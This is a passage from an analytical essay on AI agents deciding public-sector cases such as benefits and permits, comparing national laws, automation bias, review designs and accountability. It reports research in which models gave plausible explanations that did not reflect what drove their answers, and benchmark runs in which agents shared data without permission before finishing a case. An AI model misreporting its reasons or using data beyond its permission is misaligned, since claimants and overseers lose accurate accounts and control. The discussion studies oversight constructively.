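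Much corruption also happens before any bid arrives, when an official writes the specification so that only one company can meet it. An agent that scored the bids correctly would still choose the favoured company, and the award would look fairer. An agent that compared specifications across hundreds of tenders and flagged suspicious ones might do more good, and it would not need the power to decide anything.

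### The case for moving fast

*The Agentic State*, a 2025 white paper by Luukas Ilves (a former chief information officer of the Estonian government), Manuel Kilian and others, makes the general case for adopting agents quickly. It argues that governments should redesign their work so that agents pursue the outcomes people need, instead of adding AI to old procedures one form at a time. It also argues that waiting is risky, because citizens and companies are adopting agents anyway and will outpace an office that works by hand. The surge of cases in Germany's social courts gives that argument some support.

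Slow and mistaken decisions also harm people now. American unemployment payments arrived late during the pandemic, and judges in Michigan changed many decisions even after automatic fraud findings had ended. If an agent would do better, every month of further testing leaves people with the worse service. Al Gergawi argues similarly that AI gives people back their time. He cites productivity gains of over 40% in some sectors, but his other figure, 80,000 employees with the capacity of 800,000, would require a gain of 900%.

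In a post published in September 2026, the OECD's working group of government officials agrees that agents could bring real value but worries that capabilities are developing faster than the governance needed to keep the systems safe and trustworthy. The post does not measure that gap, and the views are the members' own. Still, the members run digital services themselves and have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. The Emirati timetable fits their description, since the first agents arrived six months before the strategy. That order is tolerable for agents that only assist, but it would not be for agents that refuse claims.

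A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *p* be the probability that a new agent is better than the existing service. Testing it first takes time *T*, and if the office launches a bad agent without testing, it takes time *D* to notice and stop it. Suppose a good agent would prevent as much harm per month as a bad one would cause. Testing first then costs *pT* on average, launching at once costs (1 − *p*)*D*, and launching at once is better only if

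p > D / (T + D)

If the test takes six months and a bad system would run for three years, roughly as long as Robodebt ran after its full launch, the office should launch early only if it is more than 86% sure that the agent is better. If it could detect and stop a bad agent within a month, 14% would be enough. The threshold should be higher where harm is hard to undo, such as the loss of a home. The formula also assumes that the test gives the right answer. Still, it suggests that governments in a hurry should focus on noticing errors quickly, and that offices that do not measure their agents' errors have the weakest case for launching early.

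### What outsiders would need to see

AlgorithmWatch found that the public registers of government AI in Britain, Germany and Switzerland were easy to consult but gave only a limited picture of how the tools affect decisions. A list of tool names would be equally inadequate for the programmes in the United Arab Emirates, Ukraine and Albania.

The Emirates would have to publish which services count towards the 50%, and whether the agent in each assists, recommends or decides. For services that affect people's rights, outsiders would also need the error rates of the old and new versions on the same kinds of case, the number of appeals, and how many succeeded. The control tower should already hold much of this data. A university or audit office could draw a random sample of cases from it and have experienced officials decide them again, with personal details removed before publication. Ministries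 should also announce which pilots they have stopped, because if fifty organisations report no failures, they are probably not looking for any.

Ukraine does not need to publish as much, because its agent does less. The main figures are how often people received the document they wanted, how often they received the wrong one, and how many gave up. The ministry should report registry errors separately from misunderstandings in the chat, since different people fix them. When it adds a service, it should state whether the agent can change a record or only request a copy.

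Albania would first need to publish the legal text that gives Diella's output any force, or state that it has none. If Diella scores bids, the government would have to publish the scoring rules before each tender and, afterwards, the scores alongside the officials' final decision and their reasons for departing from the scores. Bidders would also need to know who can change the system's instructions, and someone outside AKSHI would need to keep a log of every change.

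## Which decisions the law allows a machine to make

Officials in the Emirates have discussed sorting tasks by how much an agent may do alone. Legislators elsewhere have already done some of that sorting, mostly before language models could read a file, and they disagree about what makes a decision unsuitable for a machine. Some consider a decision unsuitable if the rule leaves room for choice. Others look at how much harm a mistake would do or whether a human took part.

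Whether the law allows a machine to make a decision can depend on the legal test involved. For example, a city's rules may entitle anyone who lives in the zone, owns a registered car and has paid the fee to renew a parking permit, and official registers record all three facts. But if a care worker quits over unsafe night shifts and claims unemployment benefit, an agency must decide whether she had good cause to leave. That depends on how bad the shifts were and what she did about them before leaving.

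### Germany: no discretion, and a law that permits automation

German authorities have been able to issue fully automated decisions since January 2017, according to a legal study by Ludwigs and Velling. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reprinted in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows this only if a legal provision permits full automation and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the facts are settled, such as whether to close a dirty restaurant or only fine it. An authority has a margin of judgement when it makes the final decision on how a vague standard applies, as examiners do when they grade a paper.

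The parking permit involves neither, but the city still may not automate it until a law allows it. One such law, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets regional broadcasters issue fee notices automatically and repeats the ban on automating decisions that involve discretion.

"Good cause" is a vague term, but German courts decide for themselves what it means and whether the facts meet it, so the agency has no margin of judgement in the technical sense. Read literally, section 35a would not prevent a machine from deciding the care worker's case. But unemployment benefit falls under the social code, which instead allows a machine to decide if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Her account of the night shifts would usually be such a reason.

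German law also requires authorities to consider significant facts that a person reports and that an automated procedure would miss, for example because the form has no box for them. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2021), a state parliament, included this duty in its own section 35a, and the federal Act contains it too. Conventional software can meet the duty only by passing the case to a human, whereas an agent can at least read what the person reported.

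### Canada: the stakes

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments that automate all or part of a decision affecting a person's rights, privileges or interests. Before launching a system, the department answers a questionnaire and publishes the result. The score puts the system at one of four impact levels, which the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* distinguishes by how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. The duties below come from the directive's 2023 text.

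| Level | Likely effects | Who may make the final decision | Outside expert review | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Slight, brief, reversible | The system | None | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | The system | At least one expert | No special approval |
| III | High, ongoing, hard to reverse | A person | At least one expert | Head of the department |
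| IV | Very high, permanent | A person | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to increase transparency, improve testing and make senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its draft of the changes, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), still required a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV. The draft also required departments to record each time an official overrode the system, which would produce useful evidence about both the officials and the system. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*.

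The directive does not bind cities, but its logic is easy to apply to the permit. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes software that only calculates or applies straightforward statutory criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. A permit that depends on an address, a car and a fee would fall outside the directive.

The care worker's case falls inside it, so the score determines whether an agent may decide alone. If the department considers a few months without benefit moderate and reversible, that points to level II, and an agent could decide alone. If it considers that she may lose her flat in the meantime, level III is more apt and a person must decide. The official in charge of the programme is responsible for completing the assessment and may also want the savings.

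The exclusion for calculations is a weakness, because an agency that misreads its own law could, by the same mistake, conclude that its software needs no assessment. Robodebt's income averaging was a calculation, and the department treated it as an application of the statute.

Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2026, is more cautious than the directive. In many settings, it recommends using agents for narrow internal tasks, with public servants making final decisions and authorising consequential actions. It is guidance, so the directive still permits automation at levels I and II.

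### The European Union: whether a human took part

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. It makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public body will normally need a law of this last kind. Refusing a parking permit has a legal effect, so even this easy task requires such a law unless an official really makes the decision.

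In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the machine proposes. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person who was then refused a loan, and it argued that it had only helped the lender to decide. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

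By the same reasoning, a recommendation to refuse a benefit could count as the decision itself. But the ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Agreement rates alone would not show whether it is strong, just as few disagreements in Nevada would not prove the drafts accurate.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned the right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might meet this requirement, but handing over a formula would not. If the firm claims that the material contains trade secrets, a court or regulator must see it and weigh the customer's interest in an explanation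 against the firm's interest in secrecy.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise among member states seemed to drop the change. The states settled their negotiating position only in October (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) and must still negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing article applies for now.

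The EU's AI Act instead lists uses. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The care worker's case is on that list, while an ordinary parking permit probably is not. High-risk status does not forbid automation, but suppliers must manage risks, document the system, build in logging and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs, tell the people concerned and assess the effects on their fundamental rights before first use. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital-rights group, examined this right alongside the GDPR's protections.

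Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved the date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). A benefits agency that launches an agent this winter must comply with the GDPR and national administrative law, but it has about a year before the Act's specific duties begin.

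### Britain and Australia: permission with safeguards

Britain inherited Article 22's general prohibition, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally permit significant automated decisions if people learn of them and can make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. If the care worker quit because the night shifts had made her ill, her claim might come under those limits, although the legal question about her job would be the same.

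The safeguards apply unless a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The British data protection regulator says in draft guidance, summarised by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, that a token check is not enough and that the reviewer must understand the basis of the output and have real authority to override it. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for further regulations on what "meaningful" means.

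Australia's social security law lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats each decision as that official's own. The law makes no exception for decisions that involve discretion. Britain has had a similar provision for social security since 1998. These provisions establish who is answerable for a decision but, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed, they do not ensure that the decision is correct.

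The 2018 tax case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* shows what can happen without a provision of this kind. A taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest he owed if he paid a lump sum. He paid, and the tax office then claimed the interest. The Federal Court held, with one judge dissenting, that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding. An AI agent could send thousands of such letters, and people who relied on them might find that they were not legally decisions.

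After the Robodebt Royal Commission, the Australian government said it would consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and it consulted on one in late 2024. A narrower reform takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will then have to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. A claimant will be able to learn from such a policy that decisions are automated, but not why her own claim was refused. According to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*, separate guidance on agents recommends named human accountability, auditable records of decisions and central "control towers" like the one the Emirates plan.

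### The United States: who is on the payroll

The American rule for unemployment insurance began as a remedy for political patronage. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 1939, when Congress required states to hire the programme's staff on merit after reports of long delays and incompetent political appointees. Decades later, the Labor Department used the same requirement to decide what work states could contract out, and the requirement then came to limit the use of machines as well.

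In a January 2021 letter, the department reserved several tasks for merit staff, including advising claimants on eligibility, analysing facts to make a determination, and making the determination. The letter also forbids automated findings of fraud or overpayment. States have more freedom over recording answers to questionnaires and data entry that requires no discretion.

Yet the department's 2012 handbook accepts that some states let software decide limited issues, such as whether a claimant was available for work, and permits this where the facts "lead to only one conclusion". The two documents are hard to reconcile, and Ho and colleagues think the handbook's limit would be very difficult to enforce. Facts can seem to lead to only one conclusion because nobody has asked the question that would complicate them.

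The care worker's case fails both versions, since the facts about her night shifts are disputed and could support more than one conclusion. It is harder to say whether a machine may assist with her claim. Read strictly, the letter could forbid a chatbot that tells her whether she qualifies, and perhaps also a tool that analyses her file for the adjudicator. Ho and colleagues blame this uncertainty for making states choose between paying late and breaking rules during the pandemic, when claims rose as much as 33-fold.

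The rule's ban on automated findings of overpayment would have stopped both MiDAS and the online version of Robodebt, however confident the agencies were that their calculations followed the law. Rules based on discretion or impact offer weaker protection in such cases, because an agency must first recognise that its calculation involves a judgement.

The US Constitution adds a more flexible test. The government may not take away benefits without due process, and under the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts judge whether a procedure is good enough by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a wrongful loss and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. The Court let the government stop Eldridge's disability payments before a hearing, partly because such decisions rested mostly on doctors' written reports. The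 care worker's claim depends more on whom to believe, which strengthens the case for having a person hear her.

Rough arithmetic can illustrate the balance, though courts do not calculate it. Suppose human review of every proposed refusal cuts wrongful refusals from 8% to 5%, and each wrongful refusal costs the claimant $4,000. The review is then worth 0.03 × $4,000, or $120 a case, which is more than half an hour of an adjudicator's time costs. If reviewing permit refusals cuts errors from 1% to 0.5%, and each error costs $60, the review is worth 30 cents a case. That is too little to justify paying an official to do it, provided that a driver who complains can reach a person quickly.

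Nobody can fill in these numbers without testing the service both ways, which is why Ho and colleagues call evaluation a requirement of due process and argue that adopting AI without it is probably unconstitutional. Their argument about the risk of error is strong, but the Court in *Mathews* remarked that bare statistics rarely measure fairness well. The parties in that case cited reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted.

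### Where the tests disagree

The table gives a reading of the texts for an agent that decides alone. No court has ruled on these two tasks.

| Law | Parking permit renewal | Good cause for quitting |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, once a law permits it | Usually not, because her account calls for an official |
| Canada | Yes, if the directive's logic applied to cities | Yes at level II, no at level III |
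| EU data protection law | Yes, under a law with safeguards | The same |
| Britain | Yes, with safeguards | Yes, with safeguards, and stricter limits if it turns on her health |
| Australian social security law | Does not apply | Yes, if the department arranges it |
| US unemployment rules | Do not apply | No |

Australia could therefore automate the harder task while a German city was still waiting for permission to automate the easier one. Germany requires a legislature to approve each area of automation in advance, whereas Australia's legislature gave the department general permission and left it to use that permission well. This legal difference, rather than confidence in the technology, explains most of the contrast.

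Hardly any of these answers depends on how often the agent is right. Canada and the EU require testing, but in Canada a person must make a level III decision even if the agent would make half as many mistakes. That is defensible if people have an interest in having a human hear them out, or if nobody trusts the agency's figures. But officials will then wrongly refuse some people whom the agent would have approved. *Mathews* is the exception, because better evidence about errors can change its result.

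### Choices made before the rule applies

All these tests become harder to use when an agent prepares the facts. Suppose the law grants a benefit to anyone whose income over three months averages no more than €1,450, and leaves no discretion. A claimant's payslips show €1,200, €1,900 and €1,300, an average of €1,467, so the software refuses her. But a line on the second payslip shows that €600 of that month's total reimbursed her for tools she had bought for her employer. Without that sum, her average is €1,267, and she qualifies. If the agent's summary gives only the totals, the agent has in effect settled the claim, even though ordinary software correctly applied a fixed rule.

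Section 35a does not clearly cover this, because it concerns discretion in the decision itself. German lawyers have a separate concept for choices about how to run a case, such as which documents to request. In a dissertation on automated procedures, Machert discusses the outer limits on these choices, which include the ban on arbitrary action, proportionality and the authority's duty to investigate. Of these, the duty to investigate applies most directly to the payslip. An authority that has the document but ignores the relevant line has not established the facts, whether a person or a machine read it.

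Canada's approach to summaries is the clearest. The scope guide lists "a summary of relevant client information" for an eligibility officer as something the directive covers, even if the officer makes the final decision. Under the AI Act, a supplier could argue that summarising is only a preparatory task, which the Act can exempt from high-risk status. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people by evaluating personal aspects such as their economic situation, and a summary that helps to judge eligibility may well do that. A good summary involves both noting down a claimant's answers, which is flexible under the United States rules, and analysing them, which is reserved.

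One reply is that officials also make hidden choices about facts constantly. A tired adjudicator may skip a line on a payslip, and no statute requires her to record what she did not read. Existing software contains such choices too, as when a web form lists four reasons for leaving a job and omits the claimant's. If hidden choices about facts disqualified a decision-maker, no public office could operate.

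This reply rebuts the case for banning agents that prepare files, but agents do not compare well in every respect. A critic can point to a box missing from a form, and an adjudicator can answer questions about how she read a file, whereas an agent's omissions are not written down anywhere and every copy of the agent shares them. But an agency can give an agent the same file a hundred times to see what it leaves out, which it could never do with an adjudicator.

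An office could test for hidden discretion by having the agent extract the facts from 500 closed files, ten times each, and running the fixed rule on every version. If the outcome changes between versions in 15 files, 3% of these cases involve a real choice, regardless of how the statute is worded. Repeating the extraction cannot reveal a line that the agent omits every time, so an experienced official should also read the complete files in a sample. The office could then send cases like these 15 to a person, and the rest would be closer to the cases section 35a is meant for.

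### Are the reasons the agent gives the reasons for the decision?

Public bodies generally have to give reasons when they refuse somebody. Reasons let the claimant judge whether to appeal and let a court check the decision. Having to write reasons may also stop an official from refusing on a hunch. Section 39 of the German Act requires the authority to state the main factual and legal grounds for its decision. It relaxes this duty for some automated decisions where the circumstances do not call for reasons. That exception presumably made more sense when computers could print only standard notices than it does now that an agent can write a full page for every claimant at almost no cost.

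That page may not describe what produced the outcome. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and explained their choices with plausible arguments that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Those models are obsolete, but a newer model's explanation is still text that it generates, and it may not match the computation behind the answer. A refusal letter could cite the care worker's failure to complain to her manager when her job title or her spelling had made the difference.

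A human official may also dislike a claimant's tone, refuse the claim, and then find a paragraph in the guidance to support the refusal. Courts ask whether the stated reasons are lawful, whether the evidence supports them and whether the authority really relied on them. They seldom try to find out what the official was privately thinking. An agency that adopts an AI agent's reasons also becomes responsible for them, much as the judge in the humanities grants case treated ChatGPT's answers as the government's own.

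Adoption settles who is responsible, but it doesn't make the reasons true. An agency can get closer to true reasons by producing them before the outcome. If a model fills in a checklist with supporting quotations, as in SPEC, and ordinary software derives the outcome from the marks, the marks are the reasons in a strict sense, because changing one can change the result. The model's grounds for accepting a particular sentence as proof remain hidden, but that is a smaller gap, and a claimant can dispute a mark by pointing to another sentence in the file.

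When an agent weighs everything at once, the agency can test the agent's stated reasons by changing the facts. If the stated reason for refusing the care worker is that she didn't tell her manager, a tester can add an email in which she did. If the agent still refuses but cites something else, the first reason may not have mattered, or there may have been two sufficient grounds and the letter gave only one. The paired files that test for discrimination and the influence of style can also be used for this. The EU court's 2025 ruling allows for explanations of this kind. An office could run these tests on a sample of refusals every month. It could also run them on a claimant's file during an appeal, provided it had kept the file and the exact version of the agent that decided it.

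## Human oversight of agents inside public bodies

Many of these laws depend on an official to check the machine's work. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, asked whether public bodies are organised to check an agent's work. They interviewed six German officials in AI-related roles, each from a different agency (three federal, two state, one municipal), and compared the answers with published advice on overseeing agents. They found all six through an AI course that Schmitz coordinated, so the group probably knows more about AI than most officials.

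The published advice yields five oversight tasks. The examples in the table apply them to an agent that handles housing claims.

| Task | Example | Could existing units do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed implementation | The IT, benefits and registry offices agree who is responsible for which part | Only with more coordination between departments |
| Visibility | Staff can see what the agent is doing and step in | Partly, but caseworkers have to take part |
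| Evaluation | The office compares the agent with its own caseworkers | A specialist unit can run tests, but caseworkers must help define success |
| Security | Someone attacks the agent on purpose to find its weaknesses | Mostly, through the cybersecurity unit |
| Auditing | An independent team checks that the other safeguards work | Yes, though no settled standard for agents exists |

German agencies already have strong units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, some of which can veto a project. But project teams involve them only when something changes, such as a project starting, using a new kind of data or gaining a feature. Oversight generally stops after approval. Some interviewees said they made projects smaller before showing them to these units. Only one interviewee knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI in particular.

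This procedure suits software that changes only when someone modifies it. An agent may query a foreign-income register for the first time because a claimant mentioned a job in Austria. If every such event needed approval, the data protection officer would receive thousands of requests. Schmitz and colleagues argue that the already prohibitive burden of communication between project and compliance teams would multiply. An annual review comes too late, because an office with 100,000 claims a year makes over 8,000 decisions a month.

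Approval of each finished decision can come too late to prevent harm. In many BABA-Bench runs, the agent had shared data without permission before it finished the case, and an official who sees only the proposed decision cannot undo that. If she instead approved each of 60 steps at ten seconds a step, she would spend ten minutes on every case, mostly approving harmless searches.

Schmitz and colleagues want the departments that use agents to oversee them continuously, with central coordination. Interviewees who had worked in mixed teams of project and compliance staff reported better results. But they said that staff outside the digital units had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and saw supervising imperfect tools as a burden. The proposal depends on these staff being able to find an agent's mistakes.

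### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people mostly cannot do the checking that these policies require. He collected 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, a restriction that an agency can get around by having somebody click "approve". Fourteen stress that officials are free to disagree with the system. The other seven require "meaningful" involvement, which usually means that officials can override the system, understand it and consider all the relevant information themselves.

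Officials who are free to override an algorithm often use that freedom badly. American judges frequently rejected advice to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. London police instead trusted live facial recognition too much, judging three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. In the studies Green cites, explanations did not help people use predictions better and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Staff are also poorly placed to spot the errors of a system that their agency adopted because it outperforms them.

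The second half of the argument is that a rule requiring oversight makes a flawed system look safe, which helps the agency adopt the system and then blame the overseer. Detroit police once arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief himself had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigation was careless, but the investigators had not chosen to use such a system.

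Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can check when they are made. Much of an agent's work is easier to check. For example, a caseworker can open the lease and see whether the rent is €600. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that an official need not understand how a model works internally if she can compare its inputs with its outputs. Omissions are much harder to catch, because she would have to read the whole file to notice them. Green also mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their tool's errors. His evidence shows that an agency should not assume oversight works, but it does not show that oversight must fail.

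He proposes that an agency justify each high-stakes algorithm in writing, with evidence that its planned human checking works, and wait for public review and approval before using the algorithm. Public approval of every tool could be slow, but the evidence can come from a small trial, such as the one in Colorado with eight adjudicators and six reviewers.

### How often people accept wrong advice

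*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public. Participants completed five practice rounds to learn their own accuracy, then identified things with advice from an AI system. When the advice was wrong on an easy task, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0–21.3%). These estimates adjust for sex, age, practice scores, trust in AI and experience with it. Cadets are future officers, so they resemble officials more than most experimental subjects do, but they were not doing repetitive casework such as processing dozens of housing claims a day. In the Los Angeles trial, wrong suggestions roughly halved caseworkers' accuracy on harder material.

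The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. Some agencies also make correction harder than acceptance: staff need a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override, but can accept the machine's proposal with one click. This rule may prevent careless overrides, but it probably also makes staff let errors through. Requiring a short reason for either choice would remove the difference in effort.

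Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. According to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the result. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the other studies that did so found only weak effects. Caseworkers are also experts in their field, but a backlog gives them a reason to hurry.

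Explanations may still help with some purposes. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that fairness explanations made simulated parole decisions fairer. But making decisions fairer overall is different from catching an error such as a wrong income figure. The experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which also counts agreement with good advice.

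A more promising technique is to ask the caseworker for a preliminary decision before she sees the agent's. Green cites experiments in which this improved results. But the caseworker then does the whole job herself, so the agent saves little time. An office could reserve this step for proposed refusals or for a sample of cases.

### What review achieves

Suppose an agent decides a share *e* of cases wrongly, officials review a share *r* of all cases chosen at random, and they catch a share *c* of the errors in the cases they review. The remaining error rate is

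e(1 − rc)

If an agent gets 5% of decisions wrong and officials review every case but catch 40% of the errors, 3% of decisions are still wrong. At two minutes a case, reviewing 100,000 cases takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly two officials working full-time for a year. The review prevents 2,000 wrong decisions, which works out to 100 minutes for each. That time is well spent if a typical error costs somebody a month's rent. However, 3,000 people still receive a wrong decision that an official has approved.

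The result depends heavily on the catch rate. At 19%, the share of correct answers after wrong suggestions in Los Angeles, the error rate falls only from 5% to about 4%. At 92%, roughly the share of wrong advice that the cadets ignored on easy tasks, it falls to 0.4%. An agency can measure its own catch rate by mixing drafts with known errors into reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch, as long as it removes those drafts before they take effect.

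The formula assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct decision, which Green's evidence on judges contradicts. If they wrongly overturn a share *f* of the correct decisions they review, the error rate becomes

e(1 − rc) + (1 − e)rf

If reviewers wrongly change 1% of the agent's correct decisions (*f* = 1%), full review leaves 3.95% of decisions wrong instead of 3%. If *f* is above about 2.1%, review adds more errors than it removes. For a better agent that makes only 1% errors, with reviewers still catching 40% of them, this limit drops to 0.4%. Reviewers probably also read less carefully when one file in a hundred contains an error than when one in twenty does. Reviewing every case therefore becomes harder to justify as agents improve, unless the reviewers improve too.

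### Four ways to organise it

The table compares designs for 100,000 cases with 5,000 errors. The catch rates and times are assumptions, and the table leaves out correct decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones.

| Design | Assumptions | Hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each case | 2 minutes a case, 40% caught | 3,300 | 3,000 |
| Review of flagged cases | 10% of cases flagged, containing 60% of errors; 20 minutes each, 80% caught | 3,300 | 2,600 |
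| Random audit | 2% of cases, 30 minutes each, 90% caught | 1,000 | 4,910 before any wider fix |
| Authority to stop the system | A small team acts on audit results and complaints | Few | 5,000, but limits sudden failures |

Flagging lets officials spend ten times as long on each file they open. With these figures, it works better than having officials approve every case, as long as the flags capture more than half the errors. This is hard to achieve if the agent flags only the cases it rates as uncertain, because an agent that overlooks a missing payslip will not report uncertainty about it. Flags based on simple facts, such as two employers or a recent move, would catch some of the errors the agent misses. But people whose cases are flagged this way may wait longer, and selection for review can discriminate, as it did with the Dutch risk model.

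A random audit corrects very few errors directly, but it can expose an error that every copy of the agent makes. If one misreading of payslips causes 2,000 of the 5,000 errors, fixing it and deciding those claims again leaves about 2,950 errors. That is slightly fewer than with approval of each case, and it takes less than a third of the review time. Rarer errors require larger audits to detect. Audits do little for claimants with unusual problems, so proposed refusals and demands for repayment may still deserve individual review.

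The power to stop the system matters most when something changes. If a new rent rule raised the agent's error rate from 5% to 15%, an office handling about 1,900 cases a week would make about 190 more wrong decisions a week. An audit of 2% of cases would typically find six errors a week instead of two, so the office could notice within a few weeks. If nobody were allowed to act until the annual review, the additional errors could approach 10,000.

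This power should not belong to the team that runs the agent, especially where ratings depend on adoption, as in the Emirates. The German compliance units are a useful model because they can already veto new projects. An agency would need to extend that veto to running systems and agree in advance which error rate triggers it.

### When staff no longer decide cases

Stopping an agent is practical only if somebody can take over its work. At half an hour per case, 100,000 claims take 50,000 hours, which is about a year's work for 30 full-time officials. An office that has kept only two reviewers cannot stop the agent without also stopping payments.

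The officials who remain may also be worse at the work. Green cites Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in a 1983 article that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and cause skills to decline. In a benefits office, recruits might be affected first. If an agent takes the easiest nine claims in ten and the office cuts staff to match, each remaining official decides as many claims as before, but all of them are difficult. New staff then have no easy claims to learn on.

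It is uncertain how quickly caseworkers lose skill, and a good tool could also teach them. The two weaker adjudicators in Colorado caught up with their colleagues only when they had the tool. This suggests that they relied on it more than they learned from it, though the trial was short.

Officials could keep in practice by deciding a random share of claims from scratch, without seeing the agent's output. Doing this for 5% of claims would take 2,500 hours a year and would also give the office a blind comparison between its staff and the agent. To have 30 trained people in an emergency, the office would still need an agreement with other agencies or a slower plan for replacing staff.

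Schmitz and Bryson add a constitutional reason to keep enough people. A civil service has to carry out the elected government's laws, but it also provides stewardship, which means preserving the state's long-term ability to serve the public. They argue that stewardship depends on officials with different moral outlooks, some of whom will question an instruction or expose wrongdoing. An office with one agent and two reviewers has few people who might object to a scheme like Robodebt, although large offices can follow bad rules too.

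### Who answers for the decision

Romeo told that story in a lecture at the London School of Economics on 10 November 2026. In *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (Romeo, 2026), she also restated the traditional British rule on responsibility, the Carltona principle. Named after a 1943 court case, it makes no distinction between a minister's decisions and those of her officials. A minister can therefore be responsible for thousands of decisions she has never seen. The Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Institute of Public Administration Australia ACT*, a minister's speech about AI in the public service, states more bluntly that "the buck does not stop with AI."

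The Carltona principle concerns officials, and an AI agent is not one. According to Schmitz and Bryson, an official gives up some freedom to follow her own convictions, and in return carries little blame if she keeps to the rules. Her superiors can hold her to this arrangement because she cares about her career, income and liberty. But punishing an AI agent would achieve nothing, because a developer or operator can change what it responds to at any time. If an office treats the agent as the decision-maker, nobody answers for the result. Schmitz and Bryson call this an "ethics sink", and argue that people can avoid it because it comes from how they design the system and the institution.

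They set three conditions for using AI in a bureaucracy: lines of accountability must be clear and just and lead to people, the staff who use a system must be able to verify that it works, and the system must not weaken either legitimacy or stewardship. The second condition is the hardest to meet, given the experiments on automation bias. A caseworker who has two minutes for each file cannot verify much, and holding her responsible for the outcome would repeat what happened to the Detroit investigators.

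People should be responsible for what they could have changed. The caseworker can answer for an error that was visible in the documents she had time to read. The head of the service chose the agent, the number of reviewers and the time allowed for each case, and should answer for the errors that predictably got through. Suppliers should answer for defects that the agency could not have found. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the British Parliament, says that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

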